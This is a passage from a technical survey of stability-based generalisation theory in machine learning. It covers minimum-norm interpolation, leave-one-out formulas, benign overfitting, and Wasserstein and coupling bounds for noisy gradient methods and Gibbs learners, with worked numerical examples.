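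The positive results assume a smooth loss, which these results do not. For a smooth convex loss with $L=1$, two passes over 10,000 examples with steps of 0.01 give a generalisation gap of at most 0.04, while without smoothness the excess risk can be a constant. This problem can remain even when a low risk is attainable. In the construction of Koren and colleagues, the risk is close to zero for all permitted parameters, and Lei and Ying's rate for losses with corners stays at $1/\sqrt n$ even when a zero-risk predictor exists. The gradient of $|w\cdot x-y|$ has the same length however small the error is, so the updates do not shrink near a perfect fit as they do for a smooth loss.

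## Minimum-norm interpolation and exact leave-one-out formulas, 2019 to 2022

With the squared loss and a predictor that is linear in its parameters, one can calculate where each training run ends, so there is no need to bound the distance between two runs. Gradient descent that starts from zero with small enough steps converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, and the effect of a single example on this predictor has an exact formula.

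### How far one example moves the solution

Let $\varphi_i=\varphi(X_i)$ be the feature vector of training input $X_i$, which can be the input itself or, in a kernel method, the function $k(X_i,\cdot)$. A predictor with parameters $w$ returns $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$ at input $x$. The Gram matrix $K$ has entries $K_{ij}=\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle$, and $y$ is the vector of training labels. Suppose the training features are linearly independent, so that $K$ is invertible and an exact fit exists.

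The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the training features, $w=\sum_j\alpha_j\varphi_j$, because any component orthogonal to all of them would increase the norm of $w$ without changing any training prediction. Fitting the labels then requires $K\alpha=y$, so $\alpha=K^{-1}y$.

Now let $w^{\setminus i}$ be the solution without example $i$, and let $e_i=Y_i-\langle w^{\setminus i},\varphi_i\rangle$ be its error there. Adding the example back must leave the other $n-1$ predictions as they were, so $w$ can change only in a direction orthogonal to the other features. Within the span of all $n$ features there is just one such direction, the part of $\varphi_i$ that is orthogonal to the rest. Call it $u_i$. A step $c\,u_i$ changes the prediction at $X_i$ by $c\|u_i\|^2$, and this has to equal $e_i$. Hence

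$$w=w^{\setminus i}+\frac{e_i}{\|u_i\|^2}\,u_i,\qquad \|w-w^{\setminus i}\|^2=\frac{e_i^2}{\|u_i\|^2}.$$

Both quantities on the right can be read off from $K^{-1}$. Only $u_i$ contains $\varphi_i$, with coefficient 1, so $\alpha_i=e_i/\|u_i\|^2$. If all labels are 0 except for a 1 at example $i$, then $w^{\setminus i}=0$, $e_i=1$ and $\alpha_i=(K^{-1})_{ii}$, which gives $\|u_i\|^2=1/(K^{-1})_{ii}$. For arbitrary labels, therefore,

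$$e_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}},\qquad \|w-w^{\setminus i}\|^2=e_i^2\,(K^{-1})_{ii}.$$

For example, suppose a training set in the plane has two features, $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(0.8,0.6)$ with label 0. The minimum-norm solution for the first example alone is $(1,0)$, which predicts 0.8 on the second, so $e_2=-0.8$. The part of the second feature orthogonal to the first is $(0,0.6)$, with squared length 0.36. Adding the second example therefore moves the solution to $(1,-1.33)$, a squared distance of $0.64/0.36=1.78$. If the second feature were $(0.995,0.1)$, the error would grow only from 0.8 to 0.995 in absolute value, but the squared distance would be about 99, because the orthogonal part used to correct the error would have length only 0.1.

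Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the resulting shortcut for the leave-one-out error:

$$R_{\rm loo}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}\right)^2.$$

One matrix inversion thus replaces $n$ rounds of training. Statisticians have long used a similar formula for penalised least squares, which divides each training residual by one minus the weight of that label in its own prediction. For an interpolating solution, this formula gives zero divided by zero. With a penalty, the numerator and denominator both contain the penalty as a factor. Cancelling this factor and then letting the penalty go to zero gives the expression above.

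Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, derive a risk bound from the same geometry. Since $w^{\setminus i}$ is orthogonal to $u_i$, Pythagoras' theorem gives $e_i^2=\|u_i\|^2(\|w\|^2-\|w^{\setminus i}\|^2)$. Suppose the examples arrive one at a time and each solution predicts the next label. If every feature vector has norm at most $\kappa$, the squared errors sum to at most $\kappa^2\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the final solution. With labels $\pm1$, every misclassification has a squared error of at least 1, so the same bound holds for the number of mistakes on any sequence of data. For independent examples, the risk averaged over sample sizes from 0 to $n-1$ is at most $\kappa^2\,\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2/n$.

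This guarantee is good if the norm stays bounded, as it does in several of Liang and Recht's models with well-separated classes. With noisy labels the norm cannot stay bounded, because each of the $n$ squared errors averages at least $R^*$. So $\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2$ must be at least $nR^*/\kappa^2$, and the bound never drops below the Bayes risk. Liang and Recht warn that the norm may grow rapidly in regression.

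### The smallest norm and the condition number

In *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) ask whether stability could explain why the minimum-norm solution does well among the many that fit the data. They use leave-one-out stability in expectation, which is the mean increase in loss on a training example when that example is deleted from the training set. For a learner that minimises the training error, it bounds the expected excess risk (relative to the best predictor in the class) after training on $n-1$ examples.

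For an interpolating learner, this number equals the risk, so the bound on the excess risk is the whole risk. The bound is informative only when the labels have little or no noise.

Their main theorem bounds the stability number by way of the distance $\|w-w^{\setminus i}\|$. In linear regression with more dimensions than examples, every interpolating solution is the minimum-norm one plus a component orthogonal to the training inputs. Let $v$ and $v_i$ be the vectors that generate this extra component before and after the deletion. The distance is then at most

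$$\frac{\|y\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(K)}}+2\|v-v_i\|+\|v_i\|,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. The bound is smallest when $v=v_i=0$, that is, for the minimum-norm solution. In a simulation with 200 noise-free examples in 1,000 dimensions, the test error rose steadily as the extra component grew.

However, minimising an upper bound on the movement does not necessarily minimise the movement itself. Suppose labels are noise-free with true parameters $\theta^*$, and a learner returns the interpolating solution closest to $\theta^*$. It always returns $\theta^*$, so deleting an example changes nothing and the risk is zero. The minimum-norm solution moves with almost every deletion. This learner can't be run without knowing $\theta^*$, but it refutes Rangamani and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the minimum-norm solution has the best test error of all interpolating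 solutions. The comparison also has little content outside the linear case. For a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, $K$ is invertible, so their family of candidates contains a single function.

For kernels, Rangamani and colleagues' bound on the movement contains the condition number of $K$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Numerical analysts use this number to measure how strongly rounding errors in the labels affect the solution of $K\alpha=y$. Rangamani and colleagues argue that it also governs statistical stability and explains double descent, in which the test error peaks where a model has barely enough parameters to fit the data, then falls again as the model grows. The condition number of a random kernel matrix peaks in the same place.

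The idea is right, but the bound is weak. If all feature vectors are orthogonal with length 1 and the labels are $\pm1$, then $K$ is the identity matrix and its condition number is 1, the best possible value. Deleting an example moves the solution by exactly 1, but the bound on this movement is $\sqrt n$. The resulting bound on the risk is of order $n$, although the leave-one-out error is 1.

The exact formula yields a tighter result. Since $(K^{-1})_{ii}$ is at least $1/\lambda_{\max}(K)$ and $\|\alpha\|$ is at most $\|y\|/\lambda_{\min}(K)$,

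$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|w-w^{\setminus i}\|^2\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\lambda_{\min}(K)}\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(K)}\cdot\frac{\|y\|^2}{n}.$$

For orthogonal unit features this gives 1, the true value. So a small condition number keeps the average movement moderate, provided the features are not too short. The norm of $w$ alone does not determine whether a moderate movement matters at a new input.

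### Leave-one-out error as an estimate of risk

If the change at a deleted example equals the risk on average, measuring that change gives an estimate of the risk. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, measured it for neural networks that behave like kernel methods. A very wide network trained with small steps makes nearly the same predictions as minimum-norm interpolation with its neural tangent kernel. They extended the exact leave-one-out formula to several classes and to kernel matrices that are not invertible, and derived a version for accuracy.

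For the kernel of a five-layer, fully connected network, the leave-one-out loss and accuracy closely followed the test values on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The agreement was already close with around 500 training images and became very precise with 20,000.

They then repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues with growing shares of wrong labels. The plain formula would compare each left-out prediction with a label that might be random, so they used the original labels instead, which needs only a small correction to $e_i$. Leave-one-out error and test error rose almost exactly together, even though the kernel fitted every label.

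Bachmann and colleagues also prove that the leave-one-out loss peaks where double descent predicts. They assume that the eigenvectors of $K$ point in uniformly random directions and that $K$ has rank $n-1$, so that a model trained on $n-1$ examples can only just fit them. The loss is then at least about $2nA$, where $A$ is a random variable with mean 1/2 whose distribution does not depend on $n$. The loss peaks because the other examples' feature vectors span nearly the whole space, so the usable part $u_i$ of one more is tiny and fitting its label requires a very large change to the weights. In an experiment with 5,000 MNIST images and random features, the test and leave-one-out losses both peaked at about 5,000 features.

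In their most realistic test, they refitted only the top layer of networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. For comparison, they did the same with networks whose weights below the top layer were random. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Pre-trained: test | Pre-trained: leave-one-out | Random weights: test | Random weights: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
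| ResNet18 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| AlexNet | 57.6 | 58.2 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| VGG16 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 49.9 |

The largest discrepancy is 1.8 points. None of these experiments covers a network whose layers all adapt to the new data, and fitting a top layer is still a linear problem. The experiments also show how accurately leave-one-out error estimates the risk, but they don't explain why the risk for ResNet18 is near its leave-one-out error of 33% rather than 60%.

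### Pure noise on a sphere

The two kinds of sensitivity can differ, as shown by a model in which everything can be calculated. Feature vectors are uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Labels are noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the features. The best predictor is the constant 0, which has risk 1. The learner is the minimum-norm interpolator, with $d\ge n+2$.

The usable part $u_i$ is what remains of a random unit vector after removing its projection onto an $(n-1)$-dimensional space. Its squared length follows a beta distribution, for which

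$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac1{\|u_i\|^2}=\frac{d-2}{d-n-1}.$$

Because the labels are independent with variance 1, $\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2$ is the expected sum of the diagonal entries $(K^{-1})_{ii}=1/\|u_i\|^2$, which is $n$ times this value. A fresh feature vector has mean square $1/d$ in every direction, so the expected excess risk is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2}{d}=\frac{n(d-2)}{d(d-n-1)}.$$

Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves the same formula.

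Replacing example $i$ changes the solution from $w$ to $w^{(i)}$. Each solution is $w^{\setminus i}$ plus a step along the usable part of its own $i$th example. Reversing the sign of $u_i$ changes neither the distribution of the features nor the error $e_i$, so the inner product of the two steps averages to zero. The mean squared movement is therefore $M=2\,\mathbb{E}[e_i^2/\|u_i\|^2]$.

The error $e_i$ combines the label, with variance 1, and the prediction of $w^{\setminus i}$. That prediction depends only on the part of $\varphi_i$ inside the span of the other features, which has squared length $1-\|u_i\|^2$ and a random direction. For a given $\|u_i\|$, the mean of $e_i^2$ is therefore

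$$1+\frac{\mathbb{E}\|w^{\setminus i}\|^2}{n-1}\,(1-\|u_i\|^2)=1+\frac{d-2}{d-n}\,(1-\|u_i\|^2).$$

Dividing by $\|u_i\|^2$ and averaging gives

$$M=\frac{2(d-1)(d-2)}{(d-n)(d-n-1)},\qquad \beta_2=\frac Md.$$

The mean squared change at the replaced input again equals the risk, which here is 1 plus the excess risk. The next table is for 100 examples.

| Dimension $d$ | Excess risk | $M$ | $\beta_2$ | $(n/2)\beta_2$ | Mean squared change at the replaced input |
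|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10.9 | 262 | 2.38 | 119 | 11.9 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 7.96 | 0.0398 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 2.04 | 0.000204 | 0.0102 | 1.01 |

All the excess risk in this model is variance, because the average prediction is 0 at every input. The Efron–Stein bound, $(n/2)\beta_2$, is exactly $(d-1)/(d-n)$ times the excess risk. The factor is nearly 11 when the dimension barely exceeds the sample size, but only 1.01 at 10,000 dimensions, where fresh-point sensitivity accounts for almost all the excess risk.

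As the dimension rises from 110 to 10,000, $\beta_2$ falls by a factor of more than 10,000. The change at the replaced input falls from 11.9 to 1.01 and cannot fall below 1, the noise variance. In benign overfitting, replacing one example therefore changes predictions very little at fresh inputs but substantially at the replaced input. This is because, in high dimensions, a fresh feature vector is almost orthogonal to the direction in which the solution moved, while the replaced example's feature vector is well aligned with it.

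The parameters are less informative, because their mean squared movement settles near 2, which by itself doesn't indicate whether the predictor is good. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* concludes that stability cannot explain benign overfitting, because any certificate that bounds the effect of replacing one training point must remain large. This is correct for certificates that bound the movement of the parameters or the change in prediction at the worst input, but it would be wrong here for a bound on the mean squared change at a fresh input.

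One might hope that better features would make interpolation harmless without so many dimensions. Holzmüller shows that they can help very little. Suppose the features have $p\ge n$ dimensions, their matrix of second moments is invertible, any $n$ of them are almost surely linearly independent, and the noise variance is at least $\sigma^2$ at every input. Label noise then contributes at least

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p+1-n}$$

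to the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator, whatever the distribution. This covers the outputs of random deep networks with smooth activation functions, among many others. With $n=100$ the bound is 9.1, 0.99 and 0.0101 in the three dimensions of the table, so the sphere is close to optimal in the last two.

This contribution is part of the variance, so the Efron–Stein inequality gives a lower bound on sensitivity, $\beta_2\ge2\sigma^2/(p+1-n)$. Under these conditions, $(n/2)\beta_2$ can tend to zero only if the number of dimensions $p$ grows faster than the sample size $n$.

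### Where the noise can hide

The sphere model has no signal, so always predicting 0 is optimal and the model cannot show whether an interpolating learner can find one. A signal can be added by making the label $\langle\theta^*,\varphi\rangle$ plus the noise, with $\theta^*$ scaled so that the signal also has variance 1. The minimum-norm solution recovers only the projection of $\theta^*$ onto the span of the $n$ training features, which leaves a share $1-n/d$ of the signal's variance unexplained. With 100 examples and 10,000 dimensions, the excess risk is about 1.00, no better than always predicting 0. Yet $(n/2)\beta_2$ is only 0.02, because $\beta_2$ does not measure bias, which accounts for the rest of the excess risk.

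Good prediction therefore needs a few directions with large variance, in which the learner can find the signal, and very many with small variance, over which it can spread the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this precise. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the features, that is, their variances along its principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after removing the first $k$:

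$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all remaining eigenvalues are equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few eigenvalues dominate, both are small. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. It separates the important directions from the tail. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, overfitting is benign if

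$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0.$$

The first condition requires the total variance to be small relative to the sample size, so that the interpolating solution does not distort the signal much. The second requires far fewer important directions than examples, as in ordinary regression. The third requires the tail to contain many more directions than there are examples, with variances similar enough that no small group of them absorbs the noise.

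Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise's contribution to the expected excess risk lies between two constant multiples of $\sigma^2(k^*/n+n/R_{k^*})$. The last two conditions are therefore necessary as well as sufficient. The first is necessary up to a logarithm. Their proof analyses the risk directly, without a stability argument.

On the sphere every eigenvalue is $1/d$, so $r_0=R_0=d$. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, $k^*$ is 0 and $n/R_0=n/d$ is small, so the noise adds little error. But $r_0/n=d/n$ is large, which is why the minimum-norm interpolator fails to recover the signal.

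Changing a single direction fixes this. Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian, with one feature of variance 1 that carries the signal and 10,000 others of variance 0.001 each. Then $r_0=11$ and $r_1=R_1=10{,}000$. With 100 examples and $k^*=1$, the three ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01. The weak features of different examples are nearly orthogonal and have a total squared length of about 10 per example, so they add roughly 10 to each diagonal entry of $K$, as a penalty would. Hastie and colleagues give the same explanation for why interpolation succeeds in a similar model.

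The learned weight on the strong feature is about $100/(100+10)=0.91$ times the true weight. If signal and noise both have variance 1, this shrinkage adds about 0.008 to the excess risk, noise in the strong direction adds another 0.008, and noise in the weak directions adds 0.01. The total is less than 0.03, although the learner fits all 100 noisy labels. Replacing an example still changes the prediction at that example's input by about 1.03 in mean square, while $(n/2)\beta_2$ is about 0.02.

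For a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions with eigenvalues proportional to $k^{-a}(\ln(k+1))^{-b'}$, Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if $a=1$ and $b'>1$, so that the sum of the eigenvalues barely converges. Many more covariances allow benign overfitting when the number of dimensions is finite but grows with $n$. The leading eigenvalues may then decay exponentially, provided that a small constant is added to every eigenvalue, the number of dimensions grows faster than $n$, and the total added variance is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small.

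Even where interpolation is harmless, it may not be the best choice. Hastie and colleagues prove that if features have equal variance in all directions, a solution with a well-chosen penalty always has lower asymptotic risk than the minimum-norm solution. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out error achieves the lowest risk possible with such a penalty, in the limit.

### Other norms, kernels and deep networks

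*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) describes the necessary and sufficient conditions for benign overfitting under the Euclidean norm as well characterised, and recent work has turned to other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves benign overfitting for a wide range of norms and finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian features can behave very differently, even for the well-studied ℓ_1 norm.

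In a fixed input dimension, benign overfitting is impossible for smooth kernels, but adding sharp spikes to the kernel makes it possible, according to the survey of earlier work in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025). Tangent kernels of standard networks are typically "tempered", meaning that their excess risk neither vanishes nor explodes as the sample grows. The nearest-neighbour rule behaves the same way.

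Deep networks that are not close to linear have no formula like $\alpha_i/(K^{-1})_{ii}$, because two minimum-norm solutions can have entirely different weights. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) therefore compare predictions in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*. They call a learner stable if, with high probability, replacing one training point changes the output at a fresh input by at most a small $\epsilon$. They prove that the whole network is stable if its first layers are stable in this sense and the next weight matrix is nearly of rank one, so that it passes on little more than a single number.

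They also construct a case without the low-rank layer in which the early layers are stable but the output is not. Even in the positive result, stability can weaken substantially from one layer to the next. For a five-layer network with an exactly rank-one second layer, $\epsilon$ grows by a factor of about 500, times an unspecified constant, if a network with weight matrices of norm at most 2 can fit the data.

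That norm limit must hold as the sample grows, which effectively rules out labels of unlimited complexity. Persistent label noise would probably violate it, since on the sphere the squared norm needed to fit pure noise grows at least in proportion to $n$. The theorem also assumes that the early layers are stable.

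## Coupling and optimal-transport arguments for sample sensitivity, 2016 to 2026

The sample determines the minimum-norm solution completely. Many other training methods make random choices, so the sample determines only a distribution of outputs, and replacing one example moves that distribution. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, can measure how far it moves.

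### The distance between two output distributions

Suppose a randomised learner always returns the parameter 0 or 1. It returns 1 with probability 0.5 when trained on $S$ and with probability 0.6 when trained on $S^{(i)}$. A coupling is a joint construction of the two outputs that keeps both of these probabilities. If the two runs use independent random numbers, their outputs differ with probability 0.5. A better coupling uses the same number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, in both runs. The run on $S$ returns 1 if $U<0.5$, and the run on $S^{(i)}$ returns 1 if $U<0.6$. The outputs then differ with probability 0.1. No coupling can do better, because the two probabilities of returning 1 differ by 0.1.

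The Wasserstein distance is the average distance under the best coupling:

$$\mathcal W_1(P,Q)=\inf\ \mathbb{E}\,\|w-w'\|,$$

where $w$ has distribution $P$, $w'$ has distribution $Q$, and the infimum runs over all couplings. In the example it is 0.1. If the two possible parameters were 0 and 10, it would be 1.

Sharing random numbers between the two runs, as Hardt and colleagues did for gradient descent, always gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be loose. If the run on $S^{(i)}$ instead returned 1 when $U\ge0.4$, its output would have the same distribution as before, but with a shared $U$ the two outputs would differ with probability 0.9.

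Let $P_S$ be the distribution of the learner's output on $S$, and suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two parameter vectors. For any coupling of $P_S$ and $P_{S^{(i)}}$ and any test point $z$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w,z)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w',z)\big|\le\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(w,z)-\ell(w',z)\big|\le L\,\mathbb{E}\,\|w-w'\|.$$

The left-hand side depends only on the two distributions, so we can choose the coupling that makes the right-hand side smallest. The change in expected loss is therefore at most $L\,\mathcal W_1(P_S,P_{S^{(i)}})$, and $\gamma$ is at most $L$ times the largest such distance. With the loss $|w-z|$ in the example, the expected loss at $z=1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a change equal to the bound.

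The squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ when the parameters are unbounded. In *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by training on one loss and measuring stability with another whose slope is bounded.

### Steps that bring two runs closer

Let $D_t$ be the distance between the two output distributions after $t$ steps from the same starting point. Suppose each step multiplies the distance by at most $\rho<1$, and the altered example adds at most $c/n$ on average. Then $D_{t+1}\le\rho D_t+c/n$, and adding up the geometric series gives

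$$D_t\le\frac cn\cdot\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\le\frac{c}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

For stochastic gradient descent on a convex, smooth loss with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ and small constant steps $\alpha$, the factor is $\rho=1-2\alpha\lambda$, and $c=2\alpha L$ as in the analysis by Hardt and colleagues. With 10,000 examples, $L=1$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.01$, these are $\rho=0.9998$ and $c=0.02$. The bound on the distance is then 0.0086 after one pass and never exceeds 0.01. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.0001 raises that limit to 1.

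Zhu and colleagues turn this calculation into a general method. If each run contracts, its parameters do not diverge to infinity, and a single step on $S$ differs from a single step on $S^{(i)}$ by order $1/n$, then a theorem on perturbed Markov chains gives a bound of the form above.

Their worked case is linear regression with random batches of $k$ examples, for which

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|I-\frac\alpha k\sum_{j\in B}x_jx_j^\top\Big\|,$$

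where $B$ is the batch and the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. A step leaves every direction orthogonal to the batch's inputs unchanged. So $\rho$ can be below 1 only if some batches have inputs that span the whole parameter space. If the model has more parameters than there are training examples, no batch does, and the recipe gives no bound. Those are the linear models that can fit arbitrary labels.

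### Gibbs learners

Some learners can be compared without following their steps at all. A Gibbs learner draws its parameters from a density proportional to

$$\pi(w)\,e^{-\tau R_S(w)},$$

where the prior $\pi$ is a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The number $\tau$ is the inverse temperature. At $\tau=0$ the learner ignores the data, and as $\tau$ grows it concentrates on parameters with the lowest training loss.

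Replacing $Z_i$ changes the exponent by $\frac\tau n(\ell(w,Z_i)-\ell(w,Z_i'))$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, that is at most $\tau/n$ in either direction. The normalising constant changes by a factor of at most $e^{\tau/n}$ as well, so the density changes by at most a factor of $e^{2\tau/n}$ everywhere, and

$$\gamma\le e^{2\tau/n}-1.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\tau=100$ this is 0.02. Above $\tau\approx3{,}500$ it exceeds 1.

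Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, treat unbounded losses. They assume that the loss is smooth and that, far from the origin, its gradient always leads descent back inwards (a condition called dissipativity). Under these assumptions the Gibbs distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. For some constant $C$ it bounds the relative entropy, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_P\ln(P/Q)$, by the slope of the log-density ratio:

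$$\mathrm{KL}(P_S\|P_{S^{(i)}})\le\frac C2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{P_S}{P_{S^{(i)}}}\Big\|^2.$$

If the gradient of the loss has length at most $L$, the slope is at most $2\tau L/n$, so the relative entropy is at most $2C\tau^2L^2/n^2$. (Raginsky and colleagues allow gradients that grow with $w$, which changes the constants.) A transport-cost inequality with the same $C$ then converts relative entropy into distance:

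$$\mathcal W_1\le\sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{2C\tau L}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma\le\frac{2C\tau L^2}{n}.$$

For a convex loss with the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ in the exponent and a flat prior, a standard result gives $C\le1/(2\tau\lambda)$. The temperature then cancels in the bound on $\gamma$, leaving $\gamma\le L^2/(\lambda n)$, which is Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for the exact minimiser.

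Without convexity, $C$ can be enormous. The general estimate of Raginsky and colleagues grows exponentially in the sum of $\tau$ and the number of parameters, and they point out that exponential growth in $\tau$ is unavoidable when the training loss has several separate minima. Under their bound, $\tau$ should therefore be of order $\ln n$, and the resulting bound on the excess risk falls only like $1/\ln n$.

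The constant $C$ overstates how sensitive the Gibbs distribution is. Suppose the training loss has two equally deep, narrow minima one unit apart, and replacing an example lowers one of them by $1/n$. The probability of that minimum rises from 1/2 to $1/(1+e^{-\tau/n})$. With 10,000 examples, the distribution moves by 0.0025 at $\tau=100$, by 0.23 at $\tau=n$ and by almost 0.5 at $\tau=10n$, so it is unstable when $\tau\ge n$. The shift depends only on $\tau/n$, but $C$ is exponential in $\tau$ because it also controls how long a random process needs to cross the barrier between the minima, which has little to do with replacing an example.

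### Noise that lets two runs meet

In practice one approximates a Gibbs learner by adding noise to gradient descent. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics takes the steps

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha\nabla R_B(w_t)+\sqrt{2\alpha/\tau}\;\xi_t,$$

where $R_B$ is the average loss on a random batch of $k$ examples and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise.

If two runs use the same noise, it cancels from the difference between them, so on a non-convex loss they can stay in separate minima. A reflection coupling gives the second run the same noise, but with the component along the line joining the runs reversed. Reflected Gaussian noise has the same distribution as the original, so the coupling is valid. The distance between the runs then fluctuates at random and eventually reaches zero. After that, the runs use the same noise and separate only when the altered example is sampled.

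Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, used this coupling to obtain bounds that do not grow with the number of steps. They assume a smooth loss with slope at most $L$ and gradients that change by at most $M$ times the distance, and add weight decay $\frac\omega2\|w\|^2$. With probability $1-k/n$ a batch misses the altered example, and the distance shrinks by a factor $e^{-\alpha/C'}$. Otherwise it grows by at most $2\alpha L$. Hence

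$$D_{t+1}\le\Big[\frac kn+\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)e^{-\alpha/C'}\Big]D_t+2\alpha L\,\frac kn.$$

The shrinkage holds for a modified distance, a concave function of the ordinary one, for which random fluctuations reduce the average. Converting back costs a factor of at most $2c_1$, and the result for any number of steps is

$$\gamma\le4L^2c_1\,\frac{k\,(C'+\alpha)}{n-k}.$$

Strictly, this applies to an idealised version in which descent and noise act continuously between batch changes. If $\omega\ge M$, $c_1=1$ and $C'$ is proportional to $\tau$ except at very small $\tau$. If $\omega<M$, $c_1=\exp(2\tau L^2(M-\omega)/\omega^2)$ and $C'$ contains the same exponential. The next table gives the bound for 10,000 examples, single-example batches, $L=M=1$ and very small steps.

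| Weight decay $\omega$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 57 | about $7\times10^{33}$ |

The loss has downward curvature of at most $M$, so weight decay of at least $M$ makes the whole objective convex. The useful row of the table therefore describes a case with no separate minima to escape.

The bound also fails for full batches, $k=n$, because the altered example then enters every step. The bound for the actual algorithm has a further error of order $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, because it relies on comparing the algorithm with its continuous version. A rate of $1/n$ then requires steps of order $1/(n^2d)$, or about $10^{-14}$ with 10,000 examples and a million parameters. Li, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Geometric ergodicity of SGLD via reflection coupling*, prove contraction for the discrete algorithm itself when the objective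 is convex outside a bounded region, which may offer a way to avoid this comparison.

Zhu and colleagues use a different argument to prove a time-independent bound of order $k/n$. They require only that the noise have zero mean, finite variance and a density that is positive everywhere, so it need not be Gaussian. The runs keep returning to a bounded region, and the next-step distributions from any two points in that region overlap. One can therefore couple the runs so that they meet with positive probability. For Gaussian noise, the guaranteed overlap vanishes exponentially as the noise variance goes to zero, and the contraction factor tends to 1.

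They also examine what remains without added noise. Suppose that for all parameters $w$ and $w'$

$$\langle\nabla\ell(w,z)-\nabla\ell(w',z),\,w-w'\rangle\ge m\|w-w'\|^2-K,$$

where $K$ measures how far the loss is from being strongly convex. The bound on the squared distance then still doesn't grow with time, but it contains a term $2K/m$ that no amount of data removes. With $m=1$ and $K=0.5$, the bound on the distance never falls below 1. As an upper bound it does not prove instability, though a single example that decides between two minima would produce just such a distance.

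### Averaging over the rest of the sample

Uniform stability compares two particular samples. A weaker comparison asks how much the output's distribution changes when one learns a single training example and nothing about the others. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization*, define the algorithmic transport cost

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathcal W_1(P_w,\,P_{w|z}),$$

where $P_w$ is the distribution of the output over random samples, and $P_{w|z}$ is its distribution given that one of the examples is $z$. The expected generalisation gap equals the average over $z$ of the expected loss at $z$ under $P_w$ minus that under $P_{w|z}$. By the same basic step it is at most $L$ times the transport cost. Averaging two families of distributions cannot push them further apart, so the transport cost is never larger than the average of $\mathcal W_1(P_S,P_{S^{(i)}})$.

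If the parameters lie in a set of diameter $\Delta$, the bound is also never worse than one based on mutual information:

$$L\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathcal W_1(P_w,P_{w|z})\le L\Delta\sqrt{\frac{I(w;S)}{2n}}.$$

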